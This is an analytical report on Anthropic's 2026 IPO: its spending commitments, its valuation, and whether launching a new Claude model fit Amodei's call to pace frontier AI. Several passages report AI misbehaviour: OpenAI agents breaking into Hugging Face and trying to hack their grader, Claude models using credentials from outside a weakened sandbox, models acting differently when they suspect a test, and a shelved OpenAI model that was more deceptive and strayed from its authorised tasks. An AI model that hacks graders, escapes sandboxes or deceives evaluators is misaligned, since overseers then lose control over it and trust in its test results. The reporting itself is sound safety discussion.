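| 26 October, first public prospectus | $630 billion | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment |
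| 2 November, amended prospectus | $895.4 billion | All spending commitments, most of them for computing and infrastructure |

Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in the October prospectus. Much of the $265 billion difference between the last two totals therefore comes from what each includes, not from new obligations Anthropic took on in the week between them.

Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. If it spread the full $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year, more than its entire run rate in October. So Anthropic had to grow a great deal just to pay for what it had already agreed to buy.

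Anthropic had plenty of money for the near term. At the end of September it could draw on $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It could have paid for its next model without an IPO, and the proceeds would mainly help with its long-term contracts.

Anthropic gave investors little reason to expect it to spend less. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and the company claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A company that believes this can't improve its profits by stopping development of new models, though it can still choose when to release each one.

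Shareholders who wanted profits sooner could have sold their shares, but they would have had little power to make Anthropic spend less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and a company set up by the co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

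### The 2028 revenue forecast

Anthropic expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported this in August and noted that Wall Street seldom looks so far ahead to value a company. *Anthropic IPO估值有多激进* (李), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, adds that two people gave the forecast and four described how banks were using it. The figure is less well supported than anything in the prospectus because it is a prediction from unnamed sources.

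The banks multiplied the expected revenue by a revenue multiple, a number based on what investors pay for similar companies. Analysts often value established businesses on their profits, but Anthropic's profits in 2026 were a poor guide to its future because it was spending so much on computing, training and staff. Analysts who used revenue instead assumed that these costs would grow more slowly than sales.

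Bankers reportedly compared Anthropic with three companies. In August, the data software company Palantir traded at about 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, while SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at about 41.6 times. None is a close match. SpaceX earns much of its money from rockets and satellites, and Palantir doesn't train frontier models.

How expensive Anthropic looks depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, calculated that $2 trillion was 43 times the company's last disclosed revenue figure, a run rate of $47 billion in May. The same $2 trillion is about ten times the revenue forecast for 2028.

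### A worked example

The following calculation is hypothetical, apart from the revenue forecast. At 12 times revenue of $195 billion, the middle of the reported range, the company would be worth $2.34 trillion in 2028. Investors who want a return of 15% a year would value it at $1.77 trillion today, which is $2.34 trillion divided by 1.15 once for each of the two years.

Now suppose that a rival's success makes investors more cautious. They expect 10% less revenue, and they will pay only 10 times that revenue:

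| Hypothetical case | 2028 revenue | Multiple | Value in 2028 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $195 billion | 12 | $2.34 trillion | $1.77 trillion |
| Lower revenue only | $175.5 billion | 12 | $2.11 trillion | $1.59 trillion |
| Lower multiple only | $195 billion | 10 | $1.95 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Both lower | $175.5 billion | 10 | $1.76 trillion | $1.33 trillion |

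The company loses about $442 billion, or a quarter of its value. If revenue falls first, it accounts for $177 billion of the loss and the lower multiple for the other $265 billion. If the multiple falls first, it accounts for $295 billion and revenue for $147 billion. The order matters because the second change applies to a value that the first has already reduced. The multiple causes 60% or 67% of the loss, depending on the order, but only because the example cuts it by 17% and revenue by 10%.

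The example is much simpler than a bank's valuation. Banks would add Anthropic's cash, more than $100 billion, and test many forecasts and rates of return. But the example shows how people who feared Astra could justify a large discount with fairly modest changes in their assumptions.

### Whether a visible lead supports both numbers

The argument for a launch was that having the best model attracts customers who may still be paying in 2028, which supports the revenue forecast. It also makes investors more confident that Anthropic will keep growing after 2028 and won't have to compete on price, which supports the multiple.

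There was only weak evidence in the autumn for cutting Anthropic's revenue forecast. A 10% cut to the 2028 figure would be $19.5 billion a year, more than Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Payment records up to October showed few customers leaving, so an investor making that cut would have had to assume that OpenAI would win a large share of projects that didn't exist yet. That could have happened, but Astra's first weeks were too short to establish that it would.

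The multiple is harder to test because it depends on investors' confidence, which can change even when customers' behavior doesn't. A new Claude model that clearly beat Astra might have reassured investors within days. If that had raised the multiple from 12 to 12.5, the value in the example would have risen by $74 billion.

Investors had a good reason to resist this argument, since many expected each lead to be brief. Suppose a launch had raised Anthropic's revenue by 10% for one quarter before OpenAI caught up. The company would have gained about $1.7 billion in sales, roughly 0.1% of a $1.4 trillion valuation. If enough of the new customers had stayed to raise 2028 revenue by 1%, the launch would have been worth about $18 billion in the example. Investors therefore needed to know whether customers gained during a short lead would stay after it ended, which they could not learn from a few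 weeks of sales before an IPO.

### Model spending against earlier profits

A launch could also make Anthropic look less profitable. Even with most of the development paid for, a popular new model needs a lot of computing capacity at once, and Anthropic was already buying some of its capacity at high short-term prices. It could have won customers from OpenAI and still reported a lower margin. The company was building its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the short-term capacity, but that would take time.

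If higher interest rates raised the required return in the example from 15% to 17%, the value would fall by only 3%, from $1.77 trillion to $1.71 trillion. Higher rates would have a larger effect by lowering the multiple of revenue that buyers would pay. If Anthropic kept 30% of its 2028 revenue as profit, a buyer paying 12 times revenue would be paying 40 times that year's profit. Most of the buyer's return would have to come from profits in the 2030s, and later profits lose more of their present value when rates rise.

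Investors who value a company on revenue can therefore disagree with those who value it on profit about the same decision. Suppose Anthropic permanently cut its spending on new models by $10 billion a year, and its 2028 revenue was 5% lower as a result. Valued at 12 times revenue, the company would be worth $88 billion less today. Valued at 40 times profit, it would gain about $300 billion from the saving, far more than it would lose from the lower revenue.

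A valuation based on revenue rewards spending on models because it leaves out the cost. Banks were valuing Anthropic this way, which favoured a launch. The investors who worried most about interest rates had good reason to distrust the method, especially with so much spending already committed. But they would still have had to explain how Anthropic could spend less on models without losing more than 5% of its revenue, which would probably have been difficult given how quickly OpenAI caught up.

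### From $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion

In June, before Anthropic's summer growth, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analyst note, what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Two months later, according to Dina, six of Anthropic's backers told the *Financial Times* that they expected $2 trillion. The backers already owned part of the company and would gain from a high price, so their figure was more a hope than an offer to buy shares at that valuation.

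Expectations had started to fall by mid-October, when the first third-quarter figures leaked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* cited a Reuters report that some investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. When the prospectus came out a week later, Primack still mentioned speculation about $2 trillion, and Tully gave a range of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

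*Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes two falls in the valuation under discussion. It fell from $2 trillion to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed investors on its financial performance. It fell again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, dropped 6.4%.

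That market fall changed what large investors would accept. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic might have to settle for less than the $1.5 trillion valuation it had been seeking. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff* reported that some prospective investors wanted a valuation nearer $1 trillion, while others suggested raising less money or delaying the listing.

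Nolan connected the sell-off to the midterm elections. The Democrats had made major gains, and investors feared stricter regulation of AI and more scrutiny of data centres. In September, two people had told Reuters that the elections would not affect the IPO much. If Nolan's explanation is right, they were wrong, and Anthropic might have got a better price by listing in October as planned. Worries about AI safety and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, one of Anthropic's partners, also made investors nervous.

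The range of $70 to $78 put the valuation at roughly $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, slightly higher than the figures discussed the previous week. Anthropic kept that range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, even though Nvidia's chief executive had resigned and the Nasdaq had fallen by about another 4%.

None of these accounts names Astra as a cause. It may still have contributed to the first and larger step, which followed the third-quarter results, because Mowshowitz thought Astra was one reason for the slower growth. A fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion is 25%, the same as in the worked example. But Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's valuation on prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, had fallen by only about 4% on the leaked figures. He thought bettors already knew that its models had been going through a bad period.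 There may also never have been many buyers ready to pay $2 trillion.

Investors had less reason to doubt the revenue forecast in November than in September. The run rate had grown by about $10 billion in October, and at that pace it would pass $195 billion in about a year. The expected valuation fell anyway, so the multiple probably changed more than the forecast. Anthropic had also become cheap next to the companies bankers had compared it with. If its fourth-quarter revenue matched October's run rate, its 2026 revenue would be about $54 billion. A valuation of $1.4 trillion would be about 26 times that, compared with more than 40 times for SpaceX and Cloudflare in August. Share prices had fallen since August, so the gap was probably smaller.

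Experts quoted in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026) called the lower price a "smart" strategy. The lower price cost Anthropic little because it was selling only a small part of the company. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price. Including those purchases and the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the whole sale would total about $100 billion at the top of the price range, the amount people had expected at a $2 trillion valuation.

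A launch that raised the share price by 10% would have brought Anthropic about $6 billion more, equal to 4% of the cash and credit it already had. Its existing shareholders would have gained more than $120 billion on paper. They included the seven co-founders, who each planned to sell about $250 million of shares and keep more than $17 billion, according to ABC News. Existing shareholders therefore had a much stronger financial reason than the company to want a new model released before the IPO.

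## Whether a launch fitted Amodei's call to slow down

A launch would not have broken any promise Dario Amodei made in his essay of 12 September. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but expected them to do it together. He committed Anthropic to only one step alone, which was to let in outside evaluators. Critics still had a fair complaint, because the motive Reuters reported was the kind of commercial pressure he had warned about, and Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally.

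### What Amodei asked companies to do

Amodei wanted companies to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the software that was grading them, though nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

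He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees, check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic immediately, other companies when governments require it |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The industry, with government support |
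| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify compliance | Governments |

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (make them reliably do what their developers intend). Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

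*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. They gave up little by supporting the call. OpenAI was already selling Astra, and Musk's SpaceXAI was so far behind in business sales that it would probably have gained if the leaders had slowed.

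Altman had taken a similar position before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. OpenAI had also helped word *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

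### The charge of inconsistency

The Reuters report came out six days after the essay. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic considers launching new AI model in run-up to stock market listing*, called it "a contradictory moment". The argument behind that remark is that Amodei had said capabilities must improve more slowly, yet a new frontier model would improve them, and Anthropic reportedly wanted the model to compete with OpenAI before selling shares.

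Amodei did call for slowing down, but he was talking about the rate of improvement. A company whose models gain 12 points a year on some index of capability could slow to 8 points a year and still release a model that is 4 points better every six months. A single launch therefore can't show whether a company is slowing down. But Anthropic had released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 about six weeks apart, so another big improvement by mid-October would have been hard to reconcile with a slower pace.

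The second premise depends on which model Anthropic was considering, and Reuters did not report that. An Opus or Sonnet less capable than Fable 5.1 would not have extended what AI could do. A model about as capable as Astra but much cheaper to run than Fable 5.1 had the best commercial case, and its launch would also have been among the easiest to defend. Even that model could have sped up AI development somewhat, because a developer can run more AI researchers on the same computers if each needs fewer tokens.

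The third premise relies on Reuters's three unnamed sources. If they were right, this premise is the most awkward for Amodei, who wrote in the essay that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". A commercial motive gives managers a deadline and a reason to interpret doubtful safety results favourably, though it doesn't make a model dangerous.

Together, the three premises show a contradiction only if the model was a real advance and Anthropic released it at its usual pace. Many critics were making a broader point about Anthropic's priorities. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written the day before the Reuters report, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, had just ruled out a 2026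 IPO, citing safety.

Karpf also argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For instance, governments would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but a rule can help Anthropic and still make AI safer, and Karpf called the three steps "potentially good ideas".

### The February policy change and the November statement

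Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, cited this change when it organised a public statement against Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories said that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

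The organisers also accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke of the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

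More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development, so they can't all have had the same objection. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing, but criticises Anthropic in particular because it portrays itself as a safety company. It is therefore better evidence that people distrust Anthropic's image than that Claude is more dangerous than Astra.

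The February change is the most important of these charges for judging a launch. It makes the plan Reuters reported less inconsistent, since Anthropic had stopped promising to pause alone seven months earlier. In June the company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A Lawfare article quotes a leading developer, apparently Anthropic, as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Amodei's essay fits that position. But the February change left outsiders with less reason to believe that a bad safety result would stop a release.

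### Whether Anthropic had to keep up with OpenAI

Anthropic declined to comment on the Reuters report, so it never publicly defended this plan. The best defence in its general statements is that a collective slowdown doesn't require one company to give up its market. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, had similarly said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

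Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In the hypothetical version below, each number is how good the outcome is for Anthropic, from 0 to 10:

| | OpenAI waits | OpenAI launches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits | 8 | 2 |
| Anthropic launches | 10 | 5 |

Anthropic does better by launching, whether or not OpenAI launches. OpenAI faces the same choice, so both launch and each gets 5, even though each would have got 8 if both had waited. An agreement that each could verify would solve the problem, and Amodei's second step was meant to lead to one.

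By 18 September OpenAI had already launched Astra, so Anthropic was choosing between the two outcomes in the right-hand column. How much worse waiting would be depended on the length of the delay. Ramp's data showed few businesses leaving Anthropic by October, and Anthropic had plenty of cash. A delay of a month or two would probably have lost it some new projects, but a year without a competitive model could have hurt it far more. The defence is therefore a convincing argument against stopping indefinitely, but a much weaker one against waiting a few weeks.

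OpenAI might not have taken full advantage of a delay either. Altman had said the company was considering slowing down, and later in September it shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests.

Anthropic indicated that its behaviour would depend on what others did. In September it published figures on how much of its research AI was doing, how well people oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing capacity. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect these figures to change if there were coordination on the pace of AI development.

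### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hold back new models for six months, they would have had less need to cut prices. Customers could have lost the savings that competition had brought them in 2026, even if safety was the only reason for the delay.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty discourages AI companies from working together on safety, whether or not the legal danger is real, and that an agreed pause is the hardest case. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

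The legal obstacle helps explain why the two companies had no agreement in September, but not why Anthropic would need to launch a model. A company can delay its own product without consulting a competitor.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later suggested a way for companies to slow down individually. Each would adopt the same limits on capability and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This might carry less legal risk than a negotiated pause, though a court could still ask whether the companies had acted independently.

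Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from large amounts of text, and its loss falls as it gets better at predicting that text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures. But he pointed out that the loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much better at the work businesses pay for.

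### Releasing a model and training a stronger one

Anthropic could also say that releasing a finished model is different from training a stronger one. Amodei's first concern was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which happens inside the companies. Once a model is ready for release, the developer's own researchers can already use it. Keeping it from customers would reduce the risk that criminals misuse it, but would not directly slow recursive self-improvement.

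A release can still speed up development by putting pressure on competitors. The situation Reuters reported is an example. If Astra pushed Anthropic towards a launch, a Claude model that beat Astra would probably have pushed OpenAI to respond. Amodei (2026) conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published on 30 November.

He argued that a leading company could also pull others towards safer practices, an effect he called a "Race to the Top". When new employees joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. He added that a company that was not in the lead could still have this effect, but less powerfully.

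Mowshowitz (2026) used that admission against Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second or joint first place, it has less reason to accelerate the race by staying ahead. Fable 5.1 was already about level with Astra in independent tests in September, so Anthropic didn't need another model to have that kind of influence.

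A release also brings in money for the next model, though probably not enough to matter much in the short run. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026, a 10% rise in one quarter's revenue would have paid for four to five weeks of computing for research and development. The company could afford that research anyway. A popular model might have slowed the research a little, because serving customers would have used scarce computing capacity.

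The money matters much more over several years. Anthropic had committed to buying so much computing capacity that it could pay for it only if its sales kept growing, which would require it to keep releasing better models.

### Whether safety findings could have stopped a launch

One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic was evaluating the safety of its next model as part of its deliberations. Leading developers routinely test frontier models before release, so the evaluation is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done after a bad result. The best evidence would have been Anthropic cancelling or delaying a launch even though doing so hurt its own interests. It could also have published in advance which results would block a release, and let outsiders report whether the model had passed.

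Anthropic did let outsiders examine its work, as Amodei had promised. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions mean readers can't check the conclusions for themselves. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

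Karpf doubted that such evaluators could restrain the company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thought the evaluators were more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He predicted that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees around them would eventually apply for jobs there. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence of its independence, but it does not give METR the power to stop a launch.

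Anthropic made its clearest decisions to slow down on its own on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Parekh noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic had adopted at most a quarter of the wait he thought necessary. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate and argued that companies needed to stop, not just slow down. In his November essay, Amodei rejected stopping as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

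Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks, but reports differ on what it was delaying. According to Parekh, Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model until January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that it was delaying a model's release, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These may be accounts of the same decision, since a model that starts training later will usually come out later. If Parekh is right, the delay was much closer to what Amodei had called for in September, because it would slow the development of the next model as well as customers' access to it.

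Either way, Anthropic had shown that it could slow down without an agreement or an antitrust exemption. But it did so only after it had sold its shares, when a delay could no longer lower the IPO price. Parekh reported that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors did not mind. The same announcement in September would have been much stronger evidence that Anthropic was willing to put safety ahead of its IPO.

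## What Anthropic released and how the listing went

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, four days after the Reuters report, and it was probably the model Reuters had described. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and set a record on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI had roughly caught up by 17 November. On 18 November, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range. Opus 5.5 may have helped by adding revenue before the sale. Fable 5.2 is less likely to have helped, because it had been on the market for only nine days.

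### The new Claude models

| Date (2026) | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | The performance of Fable 5.1 on most work, at a 40% lower running cost than Opus 5 |
| By 29 September | Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | A new version of the mid-priced line |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Upgraded models for "the most daunting technical challenges" |

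Sonnet 5.5 cost the same as Sonnet 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Rolls Out Second Claude 5.5 Model As It Builds Toward IPO* (2026). Anthropic also released the small Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

Opus 5.5 was about as good as the best available model but cheaper to run, the kind of model that had done well in the sales figures. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* that its list prices were 20% below those of Opus 5 and that cached text cost 60% less. If every price had fallen by 20%, a 40% saving would mean that Opus 5.5 needed 25% fewer tokens. The price of cached text fell much further, so the real reduction in tokens was probably smaller.

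At full effort, though, Opus 5.5 was hardly cheaper than Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives an average cost of $5.98 per task. The company measured $6.24 for Astra in November, possibly on a slightly different version of its index. Opus 5.5's list prices were 60% below Astra's, but it wrote 260 million output tokens, about three times the median for models in its price class. Those tokens accounted for $5,200 of the test's $8,708 total cost.

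Mythos 5.2 again differed from Fable 5.2 only in its safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use it. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that both produced text up to 30% faster than version 5.1.

Their list prices were 20% below Astra's, and cached text cost $0.20 per million tokens, compared with $1 for Astra. A job in which an agent rereads 5 million tokens of cached text, takes in 200,000 new tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $6.60 with Fable 5.2 and $12 with Astra, excluding any fee for storing the text. If Fable needs twice as many output tokens, the cost rises to $10.60 and most of the saving disappears. That is possible, since Fable 5.1 used nearly three times as many output tokens as Astra in September's tests.

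### Which model Reuters described

One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic was evaluating the safety of its "next model". The next model it released was Opus 5.5, and the dates of that model's outside testing fit the source's account. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days for its pre-release evaluation. To end by 22 September, that access must have begun by 8 September, ten days before the Reuters report.

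If the model was Opus 5.5, Anthropic can't have built it in response to Astra, because outsiders were testing it within five days of Astra's launch.

Some evidence points to Fable 5.2 instead. It was at the top of Anthropic's range, as Astra was of OpenAI's, and it came out shortly before the share sale. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, called it "the company's answer to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra", though this was a journalist's description rather than Anthropic's stated purpose. Fable 5.2 also came out more than seven weeks after the Reuters report, after Anthropic had released new versions of all three of its cheaper lines.

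Reuters's own brief article on Opus 5.5, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), did not connect the model to the earlier report. A source close to the IPO might also have used "next model" loosely, to mean the next one that could compete directly with Astra. Opus 5.5 is still the better match, because Anthropic was about to release it and called it the company's most powerful model to date.

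If Reuters did mean Opus 5.5, Anthropic had almost finished deliberating when the story appeared. Opus 5.5 had also been on sale for eight weeks when Anthropic set the share price, so its launch could matter to investors in a way that Fable 5.2's could not.

### What the safety tests found

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the model as the company's first release since Amodei's call to pace the frontier, and reported that it had the best score of any model to date on Anthropic's main alignment test. The company also said that Opus 5.5 was 85% less likely than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to try to get around its limits.

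Anthropic's longer safety document, the *System Card* (2026), reported that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

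METR's evaluation can't confirm that judgement, because METR tested how much the model might speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment. METR was not paid for the work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

Anthropic again rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Its testers put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, to test whether it would use files or credentials from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the improvement since June therefore came with Opus 5.5 or earlier.

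Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so the 3.1% could be too low an estimate for ordinary use.

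### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release its own new flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company would not release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

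OpenAI kept releasing cheaper models. Riley (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* that OpenAI released two on the same day as Opus 5.5. It may have timed their release to draw attention away from Anthropic. By the time Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which Forlini noted cost less than Opus 5.5.

But the September Astra remained OpenAI's newest top-range model until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had succeeded, Fable 5.2 might have been level with it or behind it at launch. Some of Anthropic's advantage that autumn may therefore have come from OpenAI's failed safety tests.

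### How long Fable 5.2's lead lasted

Anthropic compared its new models with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had announced on 28 October but was still offering only to selected customers. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) counted 15 lines of results. Fable or Mythos led 13 of them, Carbon led one, Opus 5.5 led one, and Astra led none.

The coding results mattered most to Anthropic's business. On FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of the code-quality test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Astra 42.8%. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Astra 65.5%. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and the models did not all run at the same effort setting, so the table is better evidence of a broad improvement than of the exact gaps.

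Fable had also improved at business automation, where it had been weakest. It scored 51.4% on a test of this, behind Carbon's 53.9%. If this is the AutomationBench test that OpenAI used in September, Fable had gained 20 points in two months and passed Astra's September score of 41.4%.

Fable 5.2 could also cost less to run than Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's figures for FrontierCode 2.0. At its "high" effort setting, Fable averaged $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 got nearly the same score at its maximum setting but cost $12.82 per task, even though its tokens were half the price. At its own maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting just below. Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable for the hardest projects.

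Independent results supported the claim that Fable 5.2 had passed GPT-6 Astra. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equalled about four months of progress.

On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the index. Anthropic's lead had lasted at most eight days and ended before the company set its share price.

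In a second comparison that Epoch published the same day, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Hong tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's work and graded the results by hand against the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra reached that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

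Grading by hand can catch faults that an automated benchmark misses. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings. But the method depends on the graders' judgement, and the tasks came from a single research organisation. A business that buys AI for research and analysis would have had good reason to favour Fable 5.2. The result is less useful for predicting how the two models would handle customer service or accounts.

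### The share sale

Anthropic set its IPO price on the evening of 18 November. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83, up from the planned 825 million at $70 to $78. The sale raised $81 billion, more than SpaceX had raised in June, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*.

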